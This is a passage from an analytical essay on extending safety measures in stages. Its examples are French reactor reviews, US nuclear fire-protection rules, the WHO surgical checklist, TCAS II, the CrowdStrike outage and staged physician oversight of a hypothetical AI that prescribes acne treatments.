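ASN did ask for more. EDF had planned to do part of the work during the ten-yearly outage and the rest within about five years of reporting on the reactor's review. It then had to add a supplementary stage for measures that came out of ASN's examination, some of which needed equipment that EDF first had to qualify for very severe conditions. At 11 reactors, this stage requires a separate outage. EDF has up to eight years after its reports to install these measures at Tricastin 1 and Bugey 2, which went first, and five years at the last 20 reactors, so the first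 reactors may wait longest for some of the protection.

The staggered deadlines also complicated the paperwork. EDF expects to write about 30 sets of amendments to the operating rules, and each plant has to work out which apply to a given reactor. In December 2023, ASN agreed to regroup the requirements.

Starting early was still reasonable because ASN had already settled the objectives, and EDF was mainly unsure whether its measures would go far enough. If they didn't, EDF would have to add equipment later, which is inconvenient. Starting early would have been much harder to defend if the final decision could have forced EDF to remove what it had just installed.

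### What the generic decision left open

Tricastin 1 still needed its own decision, which came in August 2023, four years after the outage. Nuclear Engineering International reports that, after a public inquiry in early 2022, ASN allowed the reactor to continue operating, with additional requirements on the earthquakes and heat waves that EDF must plan for.

Other differences between sites emerged only when crews started work. At some plants, EDF had trouble drilling wells for the emergency water supply, getting enough water from them, or preparing the soil for the storage tanks, and ASN extended the deadlines. Crews also inject material into the soil to strengthen the ground under one type of building. They found that they had to let the building settle between injections, and EDF now plans for those pauses at other reactors.

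Workmanship can also differ where the design is identical, and the generic review of a design cannot check how each site installs it. In 2024, EDF found defects in supports for new cable trays at Blayais 1 and 2. Its calculations showed that the supports could still withstand the earthquake level that applied at the time, but the trays will eventually have to withstand a stronger one. EDF repaired the supports at Blayais 1 and, when it reported in June 2026, was still working on Blayais 2. It also checked every other reactor with the same modification and concluded that their trays met both levels.

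By the end of 2025, EDF had completed the ten-yearly outage at 25 of the 32 reactors, by its own count, and had met all 105 of that year's deadlines. ASNR describes the same 25 outages as "started or completed". ASN expected the remaining outages to run until 2031 and the last modifications until 2036.

### The 1,300 MWe reactors

For the larger reactors, ASNR issued the generic decision on July 1, 2025, before the outage at Paluel 1 began on January 2, 2026. ASNR says its experience with the 900 MWe reviews let it decide in time. Paluel 1 was back on the grid by late September 2026, according to Boursorama's *Nucléaire : l'EPR de Flamanville à l'arrêt samedi pour sa première inspection approfondie*.

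EDF and the regulator, ASNR, also simplified the work by planning the same two packages of modifications for all 20 reactors and tying deadlines mostly to planned outages instead of calendar dates. The smaller reactors mainly provided experience in how to organize a review. ASNR still needed new technical studies because the larger reactors are a different model.

This order has a drawback too. ASNR had to set the conditions before anyone had done the work on a 1,300 MWe reactor, so any installation problems at Paluel came too late to influence the decision. The specific phase has barely begun. EDF will submit its first reports on individual reactors in 2027, and each will go through a public inquiry before ASNR decides. World Nuclear News' *French regulator says 1300 MW units can operate beyond 40 years* (2025) gives 2040 as the expected end of the reactor-by-reactor reviews.

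### D.C. Cook and a fleet of unlike plants

American reactors belong to many companies and vary much more. After the fire-protection pilots at Harris and Oconee, other plants could copy the standard application, but they could not assume they needed the same physical changes, such as the extra detection system and diesel generator at Harris. D.C. Cook, the first plant to apply after the pilots, relied mostly on analysis.

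Michael Carlson, a vice president at the plant, described the work to the commissioners in the NRC's *Briefing on NFPA 805 Fire Protection* (2011). His team modeled more than 900 fire scenarios. The resulting changes were small:

- The plant would rewire the controls of ten motor-operated valves, so that overload protection already built into them would work.
- It had to wrap two short runs of cable in fire-resistant material.
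- It would return two carbon dioxide fire-extinguishing systems from manual to automatic operation.

The plant also greatly reduced the number of emergency actions staff would have to carry out by hand, mostly because its goal after a fire changed. The older approach required the plant to bring a reactor to a cold shutdown, while the new one let it hold the reactor in a stable, hot condition. A plant that had already adopted the new goal would not get the same reduction.

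Carlson warned that the analysis had taken a tremendous amount of work and that not every plant could take this approach. D.C. Cook happened to have a layout that needed few changes. Another plant that copied its short list might leave important cables exposed, because its own cables run through different rooms. Staff had also switched the extinguishing systems to manual because carbon dioxide can suffocate anyone in the room. A plant that makes the same change has to show that its workers can get out in time.

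Participants in the briefing also disagreed about how much of each plant's existing fire program the NRC could take as settled. Alex Marion of the Nuclear Energy Institute suggested that reviewers concentrate on manual actions, electrical circuit failures and the move to the new rule, and leave the rest to later inspections, because the plants had been running their fire programs for about 30 years.

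Paul Gunter of Beyond Nuclear, an advocacy group critical of nuclear power, said the owner of the Oyster Creek plant told the NRC in January 2001 that it had finished fire-protection work the agency had ordered. Two years later, according to Gunter, inspectors found an area without the required protection. The company had instead planned to send workers to operate equipment by hand during a fire. If his account is right, a program's age and the owner's word are poor evidence that the required protection is installed. Marion's proposal would save time, but it is safe only if inspectors look at the equipment before anyone relies on it.

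### Faults that identical sites share

Engineers at the D.C. Cook nuclear plant had to do a great deal of analysis that engineers at a French reactor could have shared with other reactors of the same design. The disadvantage of a common design is that the reactors can also have the same fault.

Suppose each of 50 dissimilar plants has an independent 1 in 50 chance of a dangerous flaw in its pipes. On average, one plant has the flaw, and the chance that five or more have it is about 1 in 300. If all 50 plants instead share one pipe design with a 1 in 50 chance of being flawed, the average is still one plant, but there is a 1 in 50 chance that every plant has the flaw.

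In late 2021, EDF found stress corrosion cracks, which grow when metal is under tension in a corrosive environment, in emergency cooling pipes at the French reactor Civaux 1. It then found them at other reactors, and had to shut reactors down to examine and repair them. The reactors most affected were among the newer ones, apparently because of the layout of their pipes, so the oldest reactors would have been the wrong ones to check first.

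The cracks appeared where EDF had not expected that kind of damage. ASN concluded that EDF should improve its checks in places where nobody expects deterioration. This is difficult because there are far more such places than inspectors can examine. A practical answer is to reserve part of each inspection for spots chosen at random. At the gas plants, technicians could examine the joints most likely to be worn and then a few that everyone assumes are sound.

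La Gazette France's *Nucléaire* reports that Pierre-Marie Abadie, the president of ASNR, said in October 2026 that early detection of ageing was necessary in such a highly standardized fleet. He also wanted to avoid the government having to choose between safety and the electricity supply. A shared fault could force that choice, since a country can do without one reactor more easily than without a dozen.

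A shared design does make it faster to respond to a fault. Once EDF had found cracks in one reactor, it knew which pipes to examine in the others, and it knew from the defects at Blayais which supports to check. The owner of a one-of-a-kind plant learns much less from a fault elsewhere. So a uniform fleet needs a quick way to pass on each discovery and enough spare capacity to take several sites out of service.

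### A checklist that spread without its effect

The World Health Organization (WHO) surgical checklist was far easier to copy than a reactor modification. The surgical team confirms its 19 items aloud before anesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. The items include the patient's identity, allergies, antibiotics and a count of sponges and needles.

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested a checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries, chosen to represent rich and poor settings. They recorded the results of surgery for one group of patients before introducing the checklist and for a second group afterward. Deaths fell by nearly half. Within weeks of publication, the British health service had started a nationwide program.

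From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical safety checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared a three-month period before each hospital adopted its checklist with one afterwards.

| | Eight pilot hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
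| Before | 3,733 patients | 109,341 procedures |
| After | 3,955 patients | 106,370 procedures |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% |
| Source of complication figures | Trained data collectors and clinical teams | Administrative records |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant, but the checklist may still have had an effect. The results are compatible with anything from a 20 percent reduction in the odds of death to a 3 percent increase. If the checklist caused the whole observed fall in the death rate, it prevented about 64 deaths in three months. But a benefit as large as the pilot's is very unlikely.

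Ontario's larger share of day surgery does not seem to fully explain why deaths fell less there than in the pilot. Day surgery made up about 61 percent of Ontario's procedures, compared with about 10 percent in the pilot, so its patients may have had less to gain. But among Ontario patients who stayed in hospital, the death rate before the checklist was 1.71 percent, slightly above the pilot's average, and it fell only to 1.58 percent.

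The pilot had given reason to expect uneven results. At its four hospitals in high-income countries, deaths fell from 0.9 to 0.6 percent, which could have been chance. At the four in poorer countries, deaths fell from 2.1 to 1.0 percent, which was statistically significant. Complications dropped from 21.4 to 5.5 percent at one hospital but only from 10.1 to 9.7 percent at another.

It was also unclear how the checklist worked. Haynes and colleagues tracked six basic safety steps, such as giving antibiotics on time. One hospital carried out all six for 94 percent of patients both before and after it introduced the checklist, yet its complication rate fell from 11.6 to 7.0 percent. Better teamwork may explain that, or staff may have taken more care because they were in a study. Without knowing which, nobody could say what another hospital would need to get the same result.

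### Why Ontario's result was different

One explanation is weak implementation. Each pilot hospital had a local leader, support from management, and a report on its own shortcomings before it started, and the main investigators visited every site. Ontario required no formal team training, although 97 of the 101 hospitals used an educational program or other special effort. Hospitals there reported using the checklist in at least 98 percent of operations after June 2010, but The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* (2014) draws on an editorial by patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape that questioned such figures.

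A nurse can tick every box on a surgical checklist while the surgeon is still scrubbing, so a completed form doesn't prove that the team used the list properly. Urbach and colleagues describe a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the checklist for only 39 percent of operations, and where the risk of death fell only for those patients. This seems to support careful use, though the figures probably exaggerate the benefit of completing the list, because teams may skip items in the emergencies where patients are most likely to die anyway.

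Both studies compared hospitals before and after they adopted the checklist, which is a weakness because neither had a comparison group without it over the same period. In the pilot, extra attention or some other improvement may have produced part of the gain. In Ontario, a worsening trend in surgical results could have hidden a benefit, but these results usually improve over time, and Urbach and colleagues knew of no other province-wide program that would have interfered.

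Ontario's follow-up was also short, covering the fourth to sixth months after adoption, and teams may need longer to change their habits. But the pilot found a large effect even though it counted from the first week of use, and Urbach and colleagues got similar results with longer and shorter periods. Poor implementation is a more convincing explanation than lack of time, though the pilot may have overstated the effect.

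Later evidence is more favorable than Ontario's. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, by Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, reports a randomized stepped-wedge trial at two Norwegian hospitals. According to Patient Safety Solutions' *The Great Checklist Debate* (2015), complications fell from 19.9 to 11.5 percent. Deaths fell from 1.6 to 1.0 percent, but that change was not statistically significant. The trial is better evidence that the checklist can work in a rich country, but two hospitals are too few to show how it will work in a hundred.

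*The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* includes a study of Scotland's national program, in which surgical deaths fell by 36.6 percent in relative terms. Other changes in Scottish surgery over the same years may explain some of that fall. *Safety of surgery*, a review of earlier meta-analyses, found that they agreed that deaths and complications were lower with checklists, but it rated confidence in their results as critically low.

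The checklist probably helps when a team uses it properly, but nobody can predict well how much it will help at a particular hospital. Under the sorting procedure, its wording was settled once, but someone, preferably an observer, had to check at each hospital whether teams really stopped and talked. The reduction in deaths had to be shown again, and a province with 100,000 operations a quarter was large enough to do that by randomizing the order in which hospitals adopted the checklist.

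### One valve at three plants

For the gas valve, the planners can put the sorted claims into one table. Plant A has the newer layout and its own technicians. Plant B has the older layout and relies on a visiting contractor. Plant C has the newer layout and a visiting contractor, but its winters are much colder than those at any pilot plant. All the figures are invented.

The pilot can settle a claim for some plants but not others. It establishes whether the valve seals in winter at plants A and B, but plant C needs a new test. The engineers base their first estimates of leaks prevented on the pilot's figures for each type of plant, then lower them after test releases with the slower valve. The claim about night crews depends on people's habits, so the engineers can check it only after fitting the valve.

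| Claim | Depends on | Status | Plant A | Plant B | Plant C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The valve shuts fully on a signal | Valve model and settings | Settled once, above −10°C | Accept | Accept | Accept above −10°C only |
| Closing does not loosen joints | Joint wear; limit 0.5 mm | Check at each site | 0.2 mm: pass | 0.7 mm: fail; replace joints | 0.3 mm: pass |
| The sensor detects test gas in time | Sensor maintenance; pass mark 19 of 20 releases | Check at each site | 20 of 20: pass | 16 of 20: fail; recalibrate and retest | 19 of 20: pass |
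| The valve seals in winter | Lowest temperature | Settled to −10°C; show afresh below | −6°C: accept | −8°C: accept | −25°C: test in a cold chamber |
| Share of serious leaks prevented | Layout, sensor maintenance and closing speed | Show afresh for the slower valve | 76%, down from 80% | 24%, down from 30% | Unknown until the cold test |
| Night crews leave the sensor on | Noise and supervision | Check at each site after fitting | Read the logs monthly | Read the logs weekly at first | Read the logs monthly |
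| **Decision** | | | Fit now | Repair and retest first; keep patrols | Wait for the cold test; keep patrols |

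## Setting the order and pace of the extension

The site checks sort the 45 waiting plants into those that can take the valve now, those that need repairs first, and those that must wait for a new test. The planners still have to decide which plants go first, how many to fit in each wave, and what would make them stop.

### Order and pace

The valve should go first to the plants where it would prevent the most harm. To estimate this, planners need to know how likely a serious leak is at each plant, how many people it would hurt, and what share of such leaks the valve prevents. The valve prevents 76 percent of them at plant A and 24 percent at plant B, so if the two plants are equally dangerous, plant A should go first. Plant B should go first only if serious leaks there are more than about three times as likely or as harmful, perhaps because it is next to a school. Even then, its worn joints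 should be replaced before the valve is installed.

If the planners followed that rule strictly, plants like A would fill the first wave, and nobody would learn more about the older layout until late in the extension. The planners can avoid this by reserving a few first-wave places for each type of plant.

The scarcest resource sets the pace of the extension. Suppose a fleet has 45 plants and each shuts for maintenance every two years, so 22 or 23 are available for fitting each year. If the fitters can handle 15 plants a year and the inspectors can check only 12, the extension will take almost four years. Hiring more fitters would not shorten this, but hiring one more inspector, who could check four more plants a year, would cut it to three years. The fitters would then be the limit.

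Finding faults also takes time. If the valve has a fault that appears about once in every two plant-years, engineers who watch five plants for three months have a 46 percent chance of seeing it. Watching ten plants for six months raises the chance to 92 percent. While the engineers watch, the fitters can lay pipe and wiring at the next plants, and wait to install the valve until the engineers are satisfied.

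### Hold points, stopping rules and rollback

A hold point works best if the planners write down its conditions before the first wave, when nobody yet has a schedule to defend. The plan for the valve might look like this.

| Wave | Plants | Conditions for starting the next wave |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, with at least one of each type | Six months of operation; the valve has caused no leaks |
| 2 | 10 | Three more months; no more than six needless closures at these plants |
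| 3 | 15 | No new kind of fault; inspectors have no backlog |
| 4 | 15, including the late repairs and the cold plants | None |

The limit of six needless closures is a *stopping rule*, meaning that a seventh automatically halts the extension. The engineers expect each valve to close needlessly about once a year, or 2.5 closures across ten plants in three months. If they are right, the chance of seven or more is 1.4 percent. If the true rate is four times as high, the chance is 87 percent, so the rule will probably catch the problem. A stricter rule that halted the extension at four closures would do so 24 percent of the time even if the valves closed needlessly no more often than expected.

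Counting events before acting makes sense for nuisances, but if a valve causes a serious leak, one event is enough to stop new fittings while engineers find out why. Stopping does much less harm than rollback, because rollback also removes the valve from plants where it works. The planners should name one person who can order a stop without calling a meeting, and say what evidence would allow a restart.

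Rollback gets harder as the extension proceeds. After the third wave, 35 plants have the valve, including the five pilot plants. Fitters who handle 15 a year would need more than two years to remove them all. A switch that disables the valve but leaves it in the pipe would allow rollback in a day, provided the plant still has its hand-held detectors and people who know how to patrol with them. The engineers should try the switch at a pilot plant before they rely on it.

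### Four airliners and 6,600 hours

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS II, went from a handful of aircraft to thousands within a few years. It sends radio queries to nearby aircraft and works out their distance and altitude from the replies. It divides the distance by the closing speed to estimate how soon the two aircraft will be closest. For two jets eight nautical miles apart and closing at 960 knots, the estimate is 30 seconds. The system first alerts the crew to look for the other aircraft. If the danger grows, it tells them to climb, descend or hold their course. When both aircraft carry TCAS II, the two units coordinate so that their instructions don't conflict.

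In 1981, the FAA decided to develop TCAS. The agency's head, J. Lynn Helms, announced a gradual approach, and *TCAS Development and the Federal Role* quotes him: "First we're going to crawl with TCAS, then walk, then jog, then run."

According to the FAA's booklet on the system, Piedmont Airlines began the trials in 1982 by flying a prototype for about 900 hours of passenger service with the displays hidden from the pilots. Observers on board and a recorder showed when the system would have issued an alert and whether its advice made sense. Because the pilots couldn't see the displays, a bad instruction could not mislead them. In 1987, Piedmont flew an improved version for about 1,200 hours with displays that pilots could see and act on. United Airlines then flew near-production units on two aircraft for more than 2,000 hours, and Northwest did so on two others for about 2,500. Participants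 agreed almost unanimously that the system was safe, effective and ready for wider use.

Those trials add up to about 6,600 hours. Even if no dangerous failure occurred in that time, by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as one in every 2,200 hours. *The U.S. Air Traffic Control System Wrestles with the Influence of TCAS* (Mellone and Frank, 1993) reports that more than 4,000 airline and business aircraft had the system. If each flew eight hours a day, that rate would mean almost 15 dangerous failures a day.

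The FAA would have needed about 2.9 million hours without a failure to lower the bound to one failure a month across that fleet. The whole fleet would fly that many hours in three months, but four airliners would need almost 250 years. No pilot could respond to an alert in the first 900 of the 6,600 trial hours, so the trials could show even less about pilots than that total suggests.

The trials provided even weaker evidence about encounters between two aircraft that both had the system. If a share *f* of airliners carry it and they meet at random, both aircraft have it in *f*² of the encounters between airliners. With four airliners in 4,000, that is one encounter in a million. At 10 percent of the fleet it is 1 percent, and at 80 percent it is 64 percent. No reasonable increase in trial size would have provided enough evidence, though simulation could provide some of it. The FAA ran millions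 of computer simulations, and its safety studies predicted that the system would reduce near-collisions by more than 90 percent, even though it would cause a few.

### A deadline with no time to learn

In 1986, an airliner and a private aircraft collided over Cerritos, California. The next year, Congress required TCAS II on every airliner with more than 30 passenger seats by the end of 1991. During 1988, people in the industry began to question whether the schedule was safe, and a Senate subcommittee asked Congress's Office of Technology Assessment to look into it. The office published its report, *Safer Skies with TCAS*, in 1989.

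The office's chapter *Implementing TCAS* lists what stood in the way:

- Installation would take 500 to 1,000 hours of labor per aircraft, and the industry needed about 1,000 more technicians, who were already scarce.
- Each aircraft would be on the ground for about five days. Large jets had an overhaul long enough for the work only about once in four years, so with two years left, airlines would have to pull about half the fleet out of service specially.
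- Every variation in an aircraft's design needed its own FAA approval. United had six types of aircraft but expected to need about 14 approvals.
- The same technicians had to install another safety device, a warning system for sudden changes in wind, over the same period.

The airlines' plans made the pace even more uneven than these limits required. An airline could install the wiring early and leave the expensive electronics until late 1991. That postponed the expense and reduced the risk of buying units that would soon need changes. Waiting made sense for each airline, but if they all did it, nobody would find the faults in time. Under those plans, the share of the fleet with the system could rise from under 10 percent to over 80 percent within 12 months.

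The technology office thought that a structured evaluation could identify most of the troublesome effects on pilots and controllers within a few months, but the planned jump would have left no time for one. Congress then passed a second law that allowed the FAA to move the final deadline to December 30, 1993. The law also required the agency to evaluate the system in operation during the installation (Gambarani, 1990, *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II) Transition Program*). The FAA set a first milestone of 20 percent of the fleet by the end of 1990.

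By the end of 1991, 48 percent of the designated aircraft had the system, according to *Users Differ in Views of Collision Avoidance System and Cite Problems* (1992), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. The new schedule set only dates and percentages. A true hold point would also have required the FAA to see a specific result, such as needless alerts staying below a set limit, before the next group of aircraft got the equipment.

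### What wide use exposed

Between June 1990 and October 1991, about 2,400 pilots and 1,700 controllers answered FAA questionnaires about the system. GAO reports three main complaints.

| Complaint | Instances |
|---|---|
| Needless alerts while pilots were following normal traffic procedures | 359 |
| Altitude changes of more than 1,000 feet in response to the system | 86 |
| Landing approaches abandoned unnecessarily | 30 |

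These are counts of complaints, so they don't show how often the problems occurred per flight. Some complaints were also exaggerated. An FAA contractor checked 23 of the reported changes of more than 1,000 feet and found that only five had been that large (Flight Safety Foundation, 1992).

Many needless alerts came from ordinary traffic patterns. At Dallas-Fort Worth, arriving aircraft leveled off at 11,000 feet while departing ones climbed to 10,000 feet. The system detected a departing aircraft climbing fast toward an arriving one but could not detect that its crew was about to level off. Investigators there recorded 43 instructions to change course given to aircraft in level flight, and crews obeyed 37. A software change was expected to remove about 80 percent of these false alarms. Pilots could also reduce them by climbing more slowly over the last 1,000 feet.

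The larger altitude changes had more to do with how pilots responded. Some thought "climb" meant going to the next assigned level, 1,000 feet up, when a few hundred feet would have been enough. Mellone and Frank examined 174 incident reports from January 1992 to March 1993 and found an average change of 628 feet, while the designers had expected 200 to 300. People report the incidents that bother them, so this sample probably contains more large changes than a random one would, but Mellone and Frank found that the FAA's own data also showed an average more than double the forecast.

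An aircraft that moves 600 feet without warning may come too close to a third aircraft. In 93 of the incidents, the pilot told the controller only after reacting. In a training video, the FAA had promised controllers that the system would be "transparent" to them. The controllers' union said that the FAA had deployed the system too early and that, so far, it had made flying less safe. The pilots' union strongly disagreed, and Mellone and Frank's reports partly support its view. The reports contain 52 mentions of near-collisions that the system had prevented and 22 of a loss of standard separation that it had caused.

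### Three rounds of correction

The FAA's booklet traces the later software versions to what people learned in service.

| Version | Standard issued | What prompted it | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.04a | May 1993 | Needless alerts at low altitude and when aircraft leveled off; a fault in the logic for crossing another aircraft's altitude | Fewer alerts in those situations; corrected logic |
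| 7.0 | December 1997 | Crews often moved much more than 300 feet, which disrupted air traffic control | Fewer instructions and smaller altitude changes; instructions could reverse when both aircraft had the system |
| 7.1 | June 2008 | A near-collision over Japan in 2001 and a collision at Überlingen, Germany, in 2002; pilots sometimes misread "adjust vertical speed" | Reversals in more situations; "level off" replaced the confusing instruction |

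A longer trial would have helped with these problems to very different degrees. The needless alerts had already appeared in flight tests before the extension. GAO found that the FAA and the industry decided against further tests to judge how serious they were, because the 1991 deadline was still in force. A hold point would have caught that problem without any extra flight hours. The unexpectedly large altitude changes depended on how thousands of crews understood their training, so measuring them would have required a bigger trial or a closely monitored first wave. In the two events behind version 7.1, pilots maneuvered against the system's instruction while the other aircraft was also changing altitude. That combination was so rare that the flaw only came to light after years of worldwide use.

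The FAA also had to decide how quickly to correct a measure already in wide use. In early 1992, it wanted to release the first changes immediately and finish its full checks of the software by the end of the year. Below 5,000 feet, the changes would give pilots about a fifth to a quarter less warning. Some members of an industry review group wanted the checks done first, since a change in one part of the software might cause trouble in another. The FAA replied that pilots were already ignoring the system or turning it off, and cited a 1978 crash in Florida that happened after a flight engineer silenced a ground-proximity warning. GAO saw merit and risk in both positions and asked that users at least be able to review the tests beforehand.

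Pilots could also partly roll back the system by setting it to warn of traffic without giving instructions, which the FAA allowed on final approach and in some other situations. The controllers' union wanted pilots to use only this setting until the FAA had fixed the problems. That would have ended the unexpected climbs, but also the instructions that prevented collisions. Some airlines required the full setting throughout the flight, so the same fault affected airlines differently.

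Moving the deadline was the right decision, though the FAA gained less from it than it could have. About 70 percent of airliners had the system by the autumn of 1992, months before version 6.04a was ready. Halting installation at 20 percent until that version was ready would have spared controllers much trouble but left most airliners without a system that was preventing near-collisions. Continuing was reasonable because software and training could correct the faults in already equipped aircraft. A long halt would have been much easier to defend if each correction had meant rebuilding the aircraft.

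### The queue for the new fire rule

Sites still need protection while they wait their turn. The NRC faced this problem after the Harris and Oconee pilots. According to the NRC's overview, companies had signed up 51 reactors for the new fire rule by March 2009, though several later withdrew. Many of the companies had violations of the old rule that they hoped to resolve under the new one.

To encourage companies to sign up, the NRC offered what it calls enforcement discretion. It would normally not penalize a plant for fire-protection violations that the company found during its move to the new rule. The NRC's *Interim Enforcement Policy for Certain Fire Protection Issues* (2011) sets out the conditions:

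1. The company has corrected the violation or will do so after the move, and has put interim protection in place within a reasonable time.
2. Its routine checks were unlikely to have found the violation earlier.
3. The violation was not deliberate.

The agency could still act on violations with high safety significance. Interim protection could include a *fire watch*, in which people patrol or guard an area to spot a fire early, and tighter limits on flammable materials and welding.

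The waiver makes sense because a company that traces its cables and finds a violation has made its plant safer, and if the NRC punished it for the discovery, others might look less hard. But the waiver also affected when applications arrived. The NRC had expected about 16 applications in 2007. It extended the waiver several times, partly so that companies could learn from the pilots, and each extension moved many due dates together. By 2011, the agency expected about 23 applications by the end of June, far more than its reviewers could handle.

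The NRC staff proposed to spread out the applications. In the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2011), Commissioner William Magwood wrote that with existing resources, the staff would need until the end of 2019 to review just the applications expected in 2011 and 2012. With more reviewers, the staff hoped to finish the whole program by fiscal year 2016. But a week after the staff made its proposal, the agency began turning its attention to the Fukushima accident in Japan, and several commissioners objected to taking reviewers from other safety work.

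The commission approved the staggered schedule, with about seven applications due by July 2011, ten more in each of the next two years, and the rest by July 2014. If an application failed the NRC's first check for completeness, another plant's application could take its place so that the review slot would not go unused. Chairman Gregory Jaczko wanted the agency to start with the plants where the new rule would improve safety most. But an industry group proposed the dates, subject to NRC approval, which made it more likely that the order would depend on plants' readiness.

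Applying in waves did let companies learn something from earlier applicants. D.C. Cook, in the first group, expected 40 to 50 formal questions from the NRC, compared with hundreds at the pilot plants, because its staff had studied the questions the pilots received. But the NRC scheduled its next formal review of lessons for December 2013, after the third group's applications were due, so those companies would have to write them without it.

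The schedule slipped as well. The agency received seven applications in 2011, one of which the company withdrew, and only seven more by the end of 2012. NRC figures show that 43 of the 46 reactors still committed to the new rule had approval by May 2019. NRC staff were still reviewing applications for the last two in 2020.

### Was the interim protection good enough?

At the NRC's December 2011 briefing, Alex Klein, who headed the fire protection branch, defended the waiver by saying that interim measures gave the staff confidence that plants could shut down safely while they made the change. According to the written policy, a plant also has several layers of fire protection, and most violations weaken only one of them. Inspections continued on their normal schedule.

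Paul Gunter of Beyond Nuclear told the commissioners that the waiver shielded companies from the consequences of decades-old violations. He argued that an agency that goes so long without enforcing its rules may lose the ability to enforce them, and he wanted it to resume enforcement. Warren (2008) had made a similar complaint on behalf of the North Carolina advocacy group NC WARN in *Harris, Oconee and Most U.S. Nuclear Plants Plan to Violate Fire Safety*. He wrote that some plants had relied on interim measures such as fire patrols for 20 years.

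Jaczko shared part of this concern, although he thought the new rule was good. In April 2011, he had voted for the staggered schedule but against extending the waiver, because a blanket waiver left the agency without a way to press companies to move. By December, after seven years of waivers, only two companies with four reactors had completed the change. Of the first eight applications due under the new schedule, he counted four as late, postponed or in doubt.

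Alex Marion of the Nuclear Energy Institute disliked the waiver for a different reason: it made plants look as if they were breaking the rules when, in his view, the NRC had changed its interpretation of them. He also said the institute had encouraged companies not to feel bound by the waiver's time limits and to ask for more time if they needed it. That remark supports Jaczko's point, because a deadline that companies expect to move puts little pressure on them.

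Klein's defense is convincing for a short wait but much weaker for a long one. Suppose a fire watch removes 80 percent of the extra risk from a missing barrier. After five years, the plant has run as much extra risk as it would have in one year with no watch. People on patrol also get bored, and after a decade of patrols, plant staff may stop thinking of them as temporary.

The 2011 policy did give the deadline some force, because a company that applied late lost its waiver. Two companies applied weeks or months late, but they could get the waiver back once the NRC found their applications acceptable, which led Commissioner George Apostolakis to ask what purpose the penalty served. Another company expected to be as much as a year late. After the meeting, the commission told the NRC staff to set out its options for late applicants and to respond to Gunter's criticisms.

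For the gas valve, the regulator could make interim protection more demanding the longer a plant waits. A plant might start with one patrol a shift, move to two patrols after a year, and have to store less gas after two years. Inspectors would check that the patrols happen. The company would then have a reason to install the valve when its turn comes, and the people living nearby would not bear the whole burden of the delay.

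### An update sent to every customer at once

Software lets an operator extend a measure to millions of sites in minutes, which makes it easy to do so all at once instead of in waves. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent an update to Windows computers running Falcon, its program for detecting attacks. A faulty file in the update made the computers crash. Microsoft estimated that the update disabled 8.5 million machines, including many at airlines, hospitals and banks.

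CrowdStrike already released new versions of the Falcon program in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The faulty file was a different kind of update, issued frequently to specify what suspicious behavior the program should look for. The company sent these updates to everyone at once. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review* (2024), it relied on tests from March, an automatic checker and the success of earlier updates of the same kind. The checker had a bug and passed the file. The later *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the program expected 21 pieces of information but received only 20. Earlier updates had never used the 21st, so their success was no evidence that an update using it would be safe.

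CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. That protected computers that had not yet received it, but many of the crashed machines could not stay on long enough to download the correction. Technicians had to start them in a special mode and delete the file by hand. The company could quickly roll back its own servers, but not the customers' computers that had crashed.

A very small first wave would have exposed the fault. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to one in every thousand of those machines and waited ten minutes, about 8,500 would have crashed and the rest would have been safe. Attackers move fast, and each hour of staging leaves customers without the latest protection. That may justify keeping the waves short, but not skipping them, because a fault this obvious shows up within minutes.

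CrowdStrike has since started releasing these updates in stages, first to a small test group and then to wider groups, with a rollback if problems appear. Customers also have more control over when they receive them. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) describes similar requirements for security companies in its partner program, which must release updates gradually and monitor the results. Microsoft has also built a way to send repairs to computers that can't start normally, which addresses the part of the 2024 rollback that failed.

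This kind of staging works best for immediate, obvious faults. If the file had instead made Falcon miss one type of attack, the first group of computers would have kept running, and ten minutes of monitoring would have shown nothing wrong. To catch that, CrowdStrike would have had to run simulated attacks on the first group and wait for the results before updating more computers.

### Hold points for an AI that prescribes

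Waves can also consist of cases instead of sites. Suppose a state lets an AI system prescribe acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit, and physicians' oversight loosens as the number of patients grows:

1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription.
2. From there to the 500th patient, physicians review the decisions afterward.
3. After the 500th patient, physicians check a weekly sample.

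Suppose also that the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. That limits the harm from a mistake and makes rollback simple, since the state could go back to having a physician approve each prescription.

The early stages can reveal common errors but not rare ones. If physicians find no serious mistake in the first 100 cases, the error rate could still be as high as 3 percent, by the rule of three. After 500 clean cases, the bound is 0.6 percent. The change at the 100th patient matters most for safety, because from then on a physician can discover a mistake only after the AI has issued the prescription. A quick review might still catch the mistake before the patient takes the first dose, but a review two weeks later mostly helps other patients.

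Physicians who check only a weekly sample find problems slowly. If one decision in 100 is wrong and they check 20 a week, they have an 18 percent chance of seeing an error in any week and will take five to six weeks on average to find the first. They could do better by checking more of the cases where an error is likely or would do more harm, such as patients who take other medicines, along with a random sample of the rest.

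Patient numbers alone also make a weak hold point, because the 100th patient will arrive however well the AI has done. Each stage needs a standard that the AI must meet before oversight is loosened. For example, physicians might have to agree with at least 98 of the first 100 prescriptions and find none dangerous. They should also record their own choice before seeing the AI's, since a doctor who has approved 90 sensible prescriptions in a row may check the next one less carefully.

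## Extending a safeguard across one AI developer's changing models

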